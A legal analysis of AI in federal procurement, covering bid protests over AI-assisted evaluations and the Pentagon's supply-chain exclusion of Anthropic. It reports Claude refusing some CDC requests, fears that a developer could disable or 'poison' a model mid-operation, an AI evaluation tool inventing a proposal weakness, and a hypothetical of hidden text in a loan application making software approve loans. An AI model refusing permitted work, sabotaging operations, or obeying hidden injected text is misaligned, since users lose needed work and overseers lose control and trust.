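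Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports that TRAX sued in late July. TRAX calls the false weakness a "classic AI hallucination" that cited things not in its proposal, and says no evaluator had checked it. It also says the Army's records do not show whether a person or an AI tool came up with the strengths the Army credited to the winner. The winner's price was $29.4 million higher, so TRAX argues that removing even one weakness might have changed the result. The Army declined to comment, and the case was still pending in August 2026.

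TRAX could in principle win without proving that the Army used AI, because a false statement about a proposal is an error whether a person or a model wrote it. Proof of AI use would mainly help TRAX show prejudice. GAO treated the weakness as an isolated error. If it came from a tool whose output the panel did not check, the other findings could also be unreliable, including the praise for the winner, and it would be harder to call the error harmless.

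That proof is hard to get. Salient CRGT, another contractor, alleged that a Defense Department agency had let AI do its evaluators' work, but GAO dismissed the claim as abandoned in January 2026. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) suggests that the company lacked the information to support it. The article also discusses a solicitation in which Special Operations Command told bidders that an AI tool would do a first review of their proposals and people would make the final judgments. According to the solicitation, "Any generated report data is not saved." A losing bidder could therefore read the evaluators' conclusions but not the AI output that had shaped them.

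A protester is also unlikely to question the evaluators in person, since GAO held hearings in only three cases in fiscal 2025. The National Law Review therefore advises companies to pay attention to the debriefing, where they may get their first hint that evaluators used AI.

An agency can also lose a protest because of missing records. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) reports that the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order in January 2026 because the technical evaluation explained too little for a judge to review. The protester, Eleit Technology, had not alleged any misuse of AI, but an evaluator who pastes in a model's conclusions and discards the rest of its output could easily leave the same gap. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first protest over AI scoring to succeed will do so because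 of poor documentation.

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government buying, the official who picks the winner may rely on reports that others prepared but must exercise independent judgment and document the reasons. If the official cannot explain a finding without an AI model's help, the agency will struggle to show that a person made the decision.

### Do the AI purchasing rules help a protester?

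The executive branch has also written rules specifically for buying AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22. OMB told agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor and to stop suppliers from training their models on non-public government data without consent. That December, in M-26-04, it told agencies to require truthfulness and ideological neutrality in contracts for language models. The GSA published a draft AI clause in March 2026 that would let the government use a supplier's system for any lawful purpose. In June, a presidential memorandum called for new AI buying policies at military and intelligence agencies, according to LexBlog's *Government Contracts Legal Forum*.

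A bidder probably cannot win a protest just by showing that an agency breached one of these memoranda. GAO decides whether an agency has violated a procurement statute or regulation, and generally holds that internal policy gives bidders no rights. The Court of Federal Claims also looks for a violation of a statute or regulation, and an OMB memorandum is arguably neither. A bidder might do better to argue that the agency acted arbitrarily by ignoring a directive without explanation, but that claim is weaker than Palantir's was.

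A bidder can rely on a rule once the agency copies it into the solicitation. Suppose the farm-lending agency requires each bidder to submit a document describing how it tested its model, and Northgate wins without submitting one. Calder can protest that the agency waived a requirement for its rival, whether the requirement came from OMB or from the agency itself. A company can also object before bids are due that a clause is unlawful or unreasonably restrictive. An AI developer that limits how customers use its models would have to object to the GSA clause before that deadline.

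Many of the AI rules, however, concern what the supplier does after it wins the contract. If Northgate promises not to train on borrowers' data and then does so, the agency can enforce the contract, but Calder cannot protest. GAO treats a supplier's performance as a matter between the supplier and the agency.

Agencies may also cite presidential policy to defend a purchase. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service awarded Iron Mountain a contract to scan tax filings and held no competition for it. The agency said the need was urgent because of an executive order on moving from paper to digital payments. The Court of Federal Claims sustained a protest because the agency had not adequately explained how the order made the purchase urgent, according to the law firm Pillsbury. By the same reasoning, an agency that cited a presidential order to adopt AI quickly as grounds for skipping a competition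 would have to explain how the order made its purchase of an AI system urgent.

The rules could be more useful as a source of evidence. OMB requires minimum precautions for AI uses that an agency classes as "high-impact." David Timm, a partner at Burr & Forman, told Washington Technology that few civilian agencies put bid evaluation in that class. The rest have therefore either not taken the precautions or not disclosed them. Timm expects more protests over AI errors, but thinks poor compliance with OMB's rules will make the errors harder to prove.

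### How often protesters succeed

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, GAO sustained 14% of the protests it decided on the merits, but protesters got some form of relief in 52% of cases (GAO, 2025).

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Merits decisions | Sustained | Sustain rate | Effectiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
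| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

The sustain rate covers only cases decided on the merits, which were fewer than a quarter of those filed in 2025. Many others end early because the agency agrees to fix something, and the effectiveness rate counts these along with the sustained cases. By that measure, protesters got some relief in well over 800 of the roughly 1,700 cases closed in 2025, although GAO sustained only 53. Agencies have an incentive to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the ones GAO decides are probably weaker than average.

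A protester that wins relief may still not get the contract, because the agency can score the bids again and choose the same winner, as the Pentagon did with Microsoft. GAO also counts docket numbers rather than contracts, so TRAX's protest of a single award counts as three cases. One unusual purchase can distort a year's figures. Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* attributes the jump in filings in 2023 to a single large procurement that drew many protests. The same firm reports that filings have fallen 39% since 2016.

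Agencies do not have to say why they settle a protest. If an agency discovers that its AI tool reported a nonexistent weakness in a proposal and repeats the evaluation without explaining why, GAO will probably dismiss the protest without an opinion describing the error. The published decisions may therefore understate how often AI causes errors in evaluations.

### Safety counts only if someone wrote it down

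One of the 53 protests that GAO sustained in fiscal 2025 concerned an Air Force purchase of portable satellite terminals. A bidder had asked whether the terminals had to be certified to use a military satellite network when bids were submitted, and the Air Force had said yes. ATP Gov bid about $300 million with a certified terminal. iGov bid about $180 million with a terminal that needed changes and a new certification, and the Air Force chose iGov.

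GAO found the award unreasonable because the Air Force had applied a different standard from the one it announced. ATP said that it would have offered a different and more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait. GAO recommended that the Air Force either apply the certification requirement or change the solicitation and let everyone bid again. The Air Force did neither, citing cost, delay and national security. It was the only agency that year to refuse to carry out a GAO recommendation in full. GAO reports that no agency refused in fiscal 2026.

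An AI safety requirement would work the same way. Suppose hidden text in a loan application can make Northgate's software approve the loan. If the solicitation required bidders to pass an independent test for that weakness, Calder could protest an award to a company that had failed. If the solicitation said only that the software must be secure, Calder could argue that the panel had overlooked an important risk, but the agency would have considerable freedom to decide what "secure" meant. If the agency was judging only accuracy and price, Calder would have almost no argument.

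Calder could not easily fix the problem by protesting before bids were due, either. GAO will consider a protest that a requirement is too strict, but generally not one that a requirement is too weak, because its job is to protect competition and stricter requirements tend to exclude bidders. This rule reasonably stops companies from using protests to exclude rivals, but it also means that a company that thinks a safety test is inadequate usually has nowhere to bring that complaint.

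Agencies that want strict requirements can usually defend them. The Pentagon's demand for secure data centers kept Oracle out of a $10 billion competition and survived review in two courts. Congress could also require a safety check, which a bidder could then enforce much as Palantir enforced the duty to research the market. But someone with a stake in the contract would have to bring the case. If two competing bidders built their products on the same flawed model, neither would have much reason to mention the flaw.

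## What powers let an agency exclude an AI supplier?

An agency that has doubts about a supplier can tighten the requirements in its next solicitation, decline to buy, or suspend or debar the company. Suspension or debarment keeps the company from winning new contracts anywhere in the executive branch. Section 3252 and Section 4713 let officials exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk, and the 2018 law that created Section 4713 also allows exclusion orders that cover many agencies at once. The Pentagon also publishes the 1260H list of companies it identifies as Chinese military companies.

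| Power | Trigger | Required findings | Notice to the supplier | Scope | Where the supplier can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | The agency prefers another product | A rational choice under the solicitation | Notice of the award | One purchase | GAO or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Suspension or debarment | Fraud, serious failure to perform, or a similar cause | The government needs protection from the company | Notice and a chance to reply, but exclusion can start immediately | New contracts across the executive branch | Usually a federal district court |
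| Section 3252 | An "adversary" may "subvert" a system | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | None required beforehand | The Pentagon's national security systems | Federal district court, unless the Pentagon limits disclosure of its reasons |
| Section 4713 | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product | The same, plus which purchases the exclusion covers | 30 days to reply, except in urgent cases | One purchase or a class of purchases | D.C. Circuit only |
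| Exclusion order | The same risk as in Section 4713 | A council's recommendation, which must discuss less intrusive measures | 30 days to reply | Civilian agencies, the Pentagon or intelligence agencies, or all three | D.C. Circuit only |
| 1260H list | A Chinese military company operates in the United States | Ties to China's military or defense industry | None required beforehand | Pentagon contracts, plus indirect effects | Federal district court |

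### Declining to buy

An agency needs no special power to choose a different product. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the Pentagon on most of Anthropic's claims, but still described the department as free to "select the AI vendor of its choice."

This freedom extends to contract terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. A developer that won't allow its model to control lethal autonomous weapons can't sign such a contract. But it can still sell to other agencies and to defense contractors, and it can bid for later Pentagon contracts if it changes its mind.

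### Suspension and debarment

A suspension is temporary, usually while the government investigates, and a debarment generally lasts up to three years. The usual grounds are offenses such as fraud and bribery, or a serious failure to perform a contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation adds a catch-all for any other cause "of so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects whether the company is a responsible contractor. Even when grounds exist, officials may decide not to exclude a company, and they may exclude one only to protect the government, not to punish it.

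If Northgate had hidden failed security tests from the farm-lending agency, an official would have good grounds to debar it. Debarring a developer for openly refusing a contract term would be much harder to justify, since the refusal doesn't suggest that the company is dishonest or would fail to deliver what it promised.

A company can contest a proposed debarment, but it loses access to new contracts as soon as the agency sends the notice. When agencies revised the rules in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025), one commenter objected that such a debarment was "imposed," not "proposed." The agencies kept the immediate effect, saying it protected taxpayers and had not led to overuse. They also formally recognized a milder option, in which the agency sends a letter asking the company to explain itself before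 any exclusion. They declined to extend the rules to other transaction agreements, so other rules would determine whether a debarred AI developer could still sign a prototype agreement with the Pentagon.

### The two supply chain statutes

Congress passed the original version of Section 3252 in 2010, worried that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The section, titled *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, defines that risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713, part of the *SECURE Technology Act* (2018), uses "any person" in place of "adversary" and "manipulate" in place of "subvert," and adds the risk that someone may extract data.

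The newer wording is easier to apply to an American AI company because "any person" includes a supplier with no ties to an enemy. It is less clear whether "manipulate" implies bad intent. The judges in Anthropic's case split over that question, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade group CCIA.

The statutes also differ in scope. Section 3252 covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. Section 4713 covers nearly all information technology, and the head of any executive agency can use it. The farm-lending agency could therefore use Section 4713 against Northgate, but not Section 3252.

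The Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic in letters dated March 3, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first supply chain risk designation of an American company. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days. Section 3252 alone could not justify removing them from an ordinary office computer. Neither statute lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from all business with an excluded company, so a missile maker could still use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for its own payroll.

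To use Section 3252, the secretary must consult relevant officials, make written findings and notify congressional committees. Before December 2024, the secretary also needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment. Congress removed that requirement and the limit on how far down the secretary could delegate the power. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, its regulations still required the risk assessment.

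Under Section 3252, the secretary can also withhold the reasons for an exclusion after finding that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them. In that case, the statute bars review by GAO "or in any Federal court." The Pentagon could use this secrecy to avoid most review of a weak decision. Constitutional claims might survive, because courts require very clear language before concluding that Congress meant to bar them.

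Section 4713 has more safeguards. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers must jointly recommend the exclusion, and the supplier gets notice and 30 days to respond. The agency head must consider the response before deciding and review the exclusion every year. The supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, which can read classified evidence that the supplier never sees. Congress originally set this power to expire after five years, but the current U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* keeps it in force until the end of 2033.

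### Less intrusive measures and urgent cases

Both statutes require a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" to reduce the risk. Suppose Northgate's software sends borrowers' records to an outside server. The farm-lending agency could block the connection, run the software on a closed network, or have Northgate remove the feature. Before excluding Northgate, the agency would need a reason why none of these would work, and it would have to summarize that reasoning for Congress. Because the measures must be "reasonably" available, the agency probably would not have to try a fix that cost more than replacing the software.

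An agency using a language model might test each new version before using it, or prevent the supplier from changing the model once it is installed. It might also stop buying from the developer, but a defense contractor could still build the same model into a product that the Pentagon then buys. That possibility is the best argument for an exclusion power, but the agency still has to explain why the alternatives fall short. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the Pentagon's record, or in its letters to Congress, about which alternatives it had considered for Anthropic.

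Section 4713(c) allows an agency head to exclude a supplier before giving it notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The agency must then send the notice as soon as practicable, promptly consider the supplier's response, and change its decision if appropriate. If Northgate's software were leaking military borrowers' records to a foreign government, waiting 30 days would make no sense. But if the agency had known about the leak for three months while it negotiated a renewal, its claim of urgency would be hard to believe.

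The statute does not define urgency, so the exception's reach depends largely on how closely a court checks an agency's claim of urgency. The Pentagon used this exception against Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit majority upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### Orders that cover many agencies

An exclusion order under the 2018 law starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from across the government. If the council recommends excluding a company, it notifies the company confidentially and gives it 30 days to respond. The law makes no exception to these requirements for urgent cases.

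The secretary of homeland security can then issue orders for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the director of national intelligence for intelligence agencies and their most sensitive systems. A government-wide ban requires orders from all three officials.

The director of national intelligence issued the first public order, against the software company Acronis, and it took effect in July 2025. The order has no end date and, according to the National Law Review, includes no reason. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that the GSA then removed Acronis from its online catalog and planned to remove it from its Multiple Award Schedule contracts. An order aimed at intelligence work therefore also made it harder for Acronis to sell to civilian agencies.

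Contractors must check for new orders at least every three months and have three business days to report any use of a banned product in their government work. An order against an AI developer would lead them to search their software for its models, and some might find it simpler to stop using that developer's products altogether.

### The 1260H list

The Pentagon must update the 1260H list at least once a year through 2030. To list a company, it must find that the company operates directly or indirectly in the United States. It must also find that the company either has sufficient ties to the Chinese military or contributes to China's defense industry under a policy of combining military and civilian technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026), the June 2026 update added more than twenty parent companies, some of them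 in AI. It also removed ten companies or subsidiaries because they did not operate in the United States.

Being on the list does not by itself bring sanctions or stop a company from selling to private customers, but Congress has attached other consequences. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to buy from listed companies, or to sign or renew contracts for goods or services they produce. It also cannot contract with a company that uses the same lobbyists as a listed company for certain work. A listing may make exporters more cautious, and it increases the risk of separate Treasury restrictions on investment.

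Because the contracting ban is automatic, a listed AI company needs to challenge the listing itself. It would gain little by arguing that its model is safe for a particular Pentagon project, since listing depends on the company's connections, not its product.

### Exclusion by Congress

Congress itself can also ban a supplier, as it did with Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's software, citing the risk that the Russian government could exploit it. That December, Congress banned the entire federal government from using the company's products, starting in October 2018.

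Kaspersky argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in November 2018. It held that Congress had acted reasonably to protect government computers, not to punish the company, which could still sell to other customers. Kaspersky's challenge to the Homeland Security order failed too, because the statute would have kept its products off government computers even if a court had canceled the order.

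The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that some statutory exclusions are meant as punishment. For example, Congress can require agencies to exclude anyone convicted of a particular crime, because a court has already decided who is guilty. If Congress itself names a company to exclude, the exclusion must have a protective purpose.

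An AI developer named in such a statute would be in a weaker position than one excluded by an agency, because no agency would have to produce a record justifying the ban. The developer could not bring an APA claim against Congress and would have to rely on the Constitution. The law would be more vulnerable than the Kaspersky ban if lawmakers had spent weeks denouncing the developer's political views before passing it, especially if no one had identified a security problem.

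### Exclusion without a formal power

An agency might try to avoid all these procedures by never choosing a company it dislikes. Courts call this de facto debarment, and it is unlawful because the agency has debarred the company without following the rules. In *TLT Construction Corp. v. United States* (2001), the Court of Federal Claims said a company can prove de facto debarment by pointing to a statement that the agency will not give it future contracts, or to conduct that shows the same thing.

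Losing several competitions is not enough to show de facto debarment, since the agency may have had a good reason each time. If Northgate lost five in a row, an email telling officials never to pick it would be far better evidence than the losses. Hegseth's "any lawful use" term probably would not count as de facto debarment either, because it applies to every AI supplier and any of them can accept it.

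Anthropic had unusually direct evidence that agencies were excluding it. On February 27, 2026, President Trump wrote on social media that the government "will not do business with them again" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. State Department officials passed on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS," and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. These agencies had not followed a debarment process or made their own findings under Section 4713.

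### When the president gives the order

A president's own order is harder to challenge than an agency's because of *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census, partly because of how the Commerce Department assigned overseas federal employees to states. The Supreme Court held that the final decision was the president's, because the president sends the state totals to Congress and could have told the department to revise them. It also held that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. Courts therefore could not review whether the decision was arbitrary, but they could still review whether it was constitutional.

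A company can often get around this by suing the officials who carry out the order. In 1995 President Clinton told agencies not to contract with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Business groups sued the secretary of labor, and the D.C. Circuit struck the order down in 1996 because it conflicted with federal labor law.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded presidential authority. But it ruled for Anthropic under section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions that the law does not authorize. Agencies that had taken no relevant action, or only interim steps, won on some of the claims against them.

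Some judges have held that a company cannot use the APA to challenge even an agency's action when the agency is using a power that Congress gave to the president and the president then delegated. Congress gave the powers in Sections 3252 and 4713 directly to agency heads, so a company excluded under either section does not face that obstacle, even if the president publicly demanded the exclusion.

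## Why did two courts disagree about Anthropic's exclusion?

Defense Secretary Hegseth excluded Anthropic under Section 3252 and Section 4713 on the same day, and most of the reasons for both decisions came from a single short memo. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down the Section 3252 exclusion. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 exclusion 2–1. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the statutes' wording. But the judges also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to the Pentagon's systems and how closely to examine the Pentagon's reasons.

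### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

Until the dispute, the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security work. A Pentagon security agency gave the company a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic let these users do some things it forbade its ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a person making the decision.

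In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

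They also argued in public. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on how democracies use AI for surveillance and weapons. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." When the two men met on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

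Amodei wrote in a public statement on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. President Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 the next afternoon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." He also accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and called the decision final.

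The paperwork came after Friday, February 27. Michael dated his risk memo the following Monday, and Hegseth made the formal determinations on Tuesday, March 3. On Wednesday morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic challenged the two exclusions in separate courts on the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Section 3252 case in California | Section 4713 case in the D.C. Circuit |
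|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| March 26 | The judge temporarily blocks the exclusion and the February 27 orders | |
| April 8 | | The court refuses to suspend the exclusion during the case |
| May 19 | | The court hears argument |
| June 3 | | The Pentagon reconsiders and reaffirms the exclusion |
| August 27 | Anthropic wins on most claims | |
| September 25 | | Anthropic loses, 2–1 |
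| October 13 | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

*Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed a second petition in the D.C. Circuit as a precaution after the June decision. The court decided both petitions together.

### Judge Lin's ruling on Section 3252

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case without a trial because its judge, Rita Lin, found no real dispute about the important facts. She called the Pentagon's record "slim." Its entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions.

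Michael's main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He did not explain how Anthropic could do that. Two Anthropic executives responded in sworn statements that a Claude model does not change once it is running on a Pentagon system, and that Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. They said that to change Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence against this account and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

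The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read those words as aimed at covert acts. A 2010 Senate report had described the danger as counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Michael had argued that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the definition. Lin replied that a supplier that openly takes a position on a contract is not subverting anything.

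The government also argued that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found nothing to support that prediction beyond the company's public criticism and a question one of its executives had asked about a military operation. She wrote that many suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, and that Anthropic was unique only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

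The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Michael said that reorganizations had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but nobody had changed the regulation. An intelligence official with no part in the negotiations might well have asked how Anthropic could shut Claude down.

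Hegseth had stated in writing that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available. Neither the record nor his letters to Congress discussed any such measures, so Lin held that he had not made the reasoned finding the statute requires. The government called these errors harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had not asked for more information. Lin disagreed because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more.

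She also found the exclusion arbitrary and capricious, partly because the government's reasons kept changing. On March 17 Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic would be "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, and that the company's access to models already in use was not the Pentagon's "true concern."

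Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected an agency's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match how the agency had reached its decision. The government cited a 2022 case in which the Court allowed an official to announce a preference before making a formal decision. But the agency in the 2022 case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question, while Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth's post.

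The government's other actions also made its fear hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have implied that Claude was essential to national security. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly started using.

Michael's "very close" email is weaker evidence of pretext than it looks, because he could have sincerely believed that Anthropic's restrictions were the danger and that a deal to remove them would solve the problem. But the government undercut that explanation when it told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." If the Pentagon feared that in March, a new contract would not have helped.

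The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic. It argued that because he lacked this power, he couldn't have meant what he wrote, so there was nothing to review. Lin rejected this argument. Hegseth had given a plainly worded order that took effect immediately, and he had never withdrawn it. Law firms had already warned defense contractors to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic. If the government were right, an agency could avoid review by issuing an order that clearly exceeded its powers.

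### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Section 4713

In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. They focused on how Anthropic shapes Claude before anyone uses it. Anthropic trains the model to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a "constitution," a written set of principles on matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. Katsas quoted Amodei's description of this training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality."

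The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one example from the record in the California case, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the CDC suspected bad faith or was unhappy with the result.

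The majority also relied on a dispute about a military operation overseas, according to the summary of the opinion in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, published by the AI news site Bot Mutiny. Michael wrote in his memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which made Michael doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. According to press reports in the record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and Anthropic had raised its concerns with Palantir.

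Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. In the California case, the government did not contest that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company did not object to that use of Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority still thought the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended."

The majority could uphold the exclusion only if these facts met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Under the part the majority relied on, a product is a risk if anyone might "manipulate" how it is built or runs in order to "deny" some of what it does. CCIA explains that the majority gave both verbs their dictionary meanings. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control," and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow." Under these definitions, training Claude to refuse a task counts as manipulating it to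 deny a function.

Anthropic argued that Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors, not an American company with no ties to them. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions," but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

Anthropic also pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch." The majority answered that the Pentagon cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber." The Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic will decide how to train them.

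The parties also disagreed about whether the Pentagon could have done something less drastic. In May Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges that the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But Claude can reach the Pentagon inside products that contractors build. The majority said Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude.

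The point about contractors is good, and Lin had partly addressed it by noting that Michael never mentioned it in his memo. But the majority's answer largely removes the requirement to consider less intrusive measures, because a total ban will nearly always be quicker and cheaper than working out where a product is safe to use. The Pentagon might, for example, have excluded Claude only from weapons and surveillance systems, where Anthropic's two restrictions could matter. On the majority's reasoning, it could reject that option because finding those systems would take time.

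The best argument for the Pentagon is the America First Policy Institute's claim that a supplier able to withhold or alter an important technology, or to set conditions on its use, creates a risk whatever its motives. This argument doesn't depend on any suspicion of sabotage. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes the brief in which the institute made it, the only outside brief filed on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. A commander whose software won't carry out an order during an attack is in trouble even if the restriction comes from an honest concern for safety. That is an excellent reason to buy from someone else, but whether it also makes the supplier a "supply chain risk" depends on what Congress meant by the term.

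### Judge Henderson's dissent

After full argument, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that the majority had misread the statute and that Congress had not authorized the exclusion. In April, she had sat on the panel that unanimously declined to suspend it, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

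Henderson began with the words around "manipulate." Congress listed the risks that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judges often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it. Henderson took "sabotage" and "maliciously" as signs that "manipulate" requires an intentionally subversive and deceptive act. She also read the legislative history as showing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors." Anthropic had written its restrictions into a contract and defended them openly, so it had not deceived anyone.

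Henderson also objected that the majority's definition was too broad. Under it, any supplier willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its own product. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or face the same designation. She concluded that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. That was enough for her to side with Anthropic, so she did not consider whether the Pentagon had violated the company's freedom of speech.

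Some of the text supports the majority's reading. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item on the list, which suggests it knew how to require a bad motive when it wanted one. Another item, extracting data, can be done without meaning any harm. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018, although Section 3252 already used the narrower word "adversary".

But the majority's definition is so broad that it makes the rest of the list almost redundant. If Northgate's fraud-detection software stopped accepting new users once the farm-lending agency reached the 500 it paid for, Northgate would seem to fit the definition, because it had skillfully arranged its product to decline a function. Yet nobody would call a license limit a threat to national security. Henderson's reading avoids this result. To avoid it, the majority would have to rely on the statute's other requirements, especially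 the finding about less intrusive measures, which it applied very leniently.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. This legislative history supports a reading that the statute's wording already makes plausible. It is not decisive, as Frazier acknowledges, and some judges give legislative history little weight.

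### How much the wording explains

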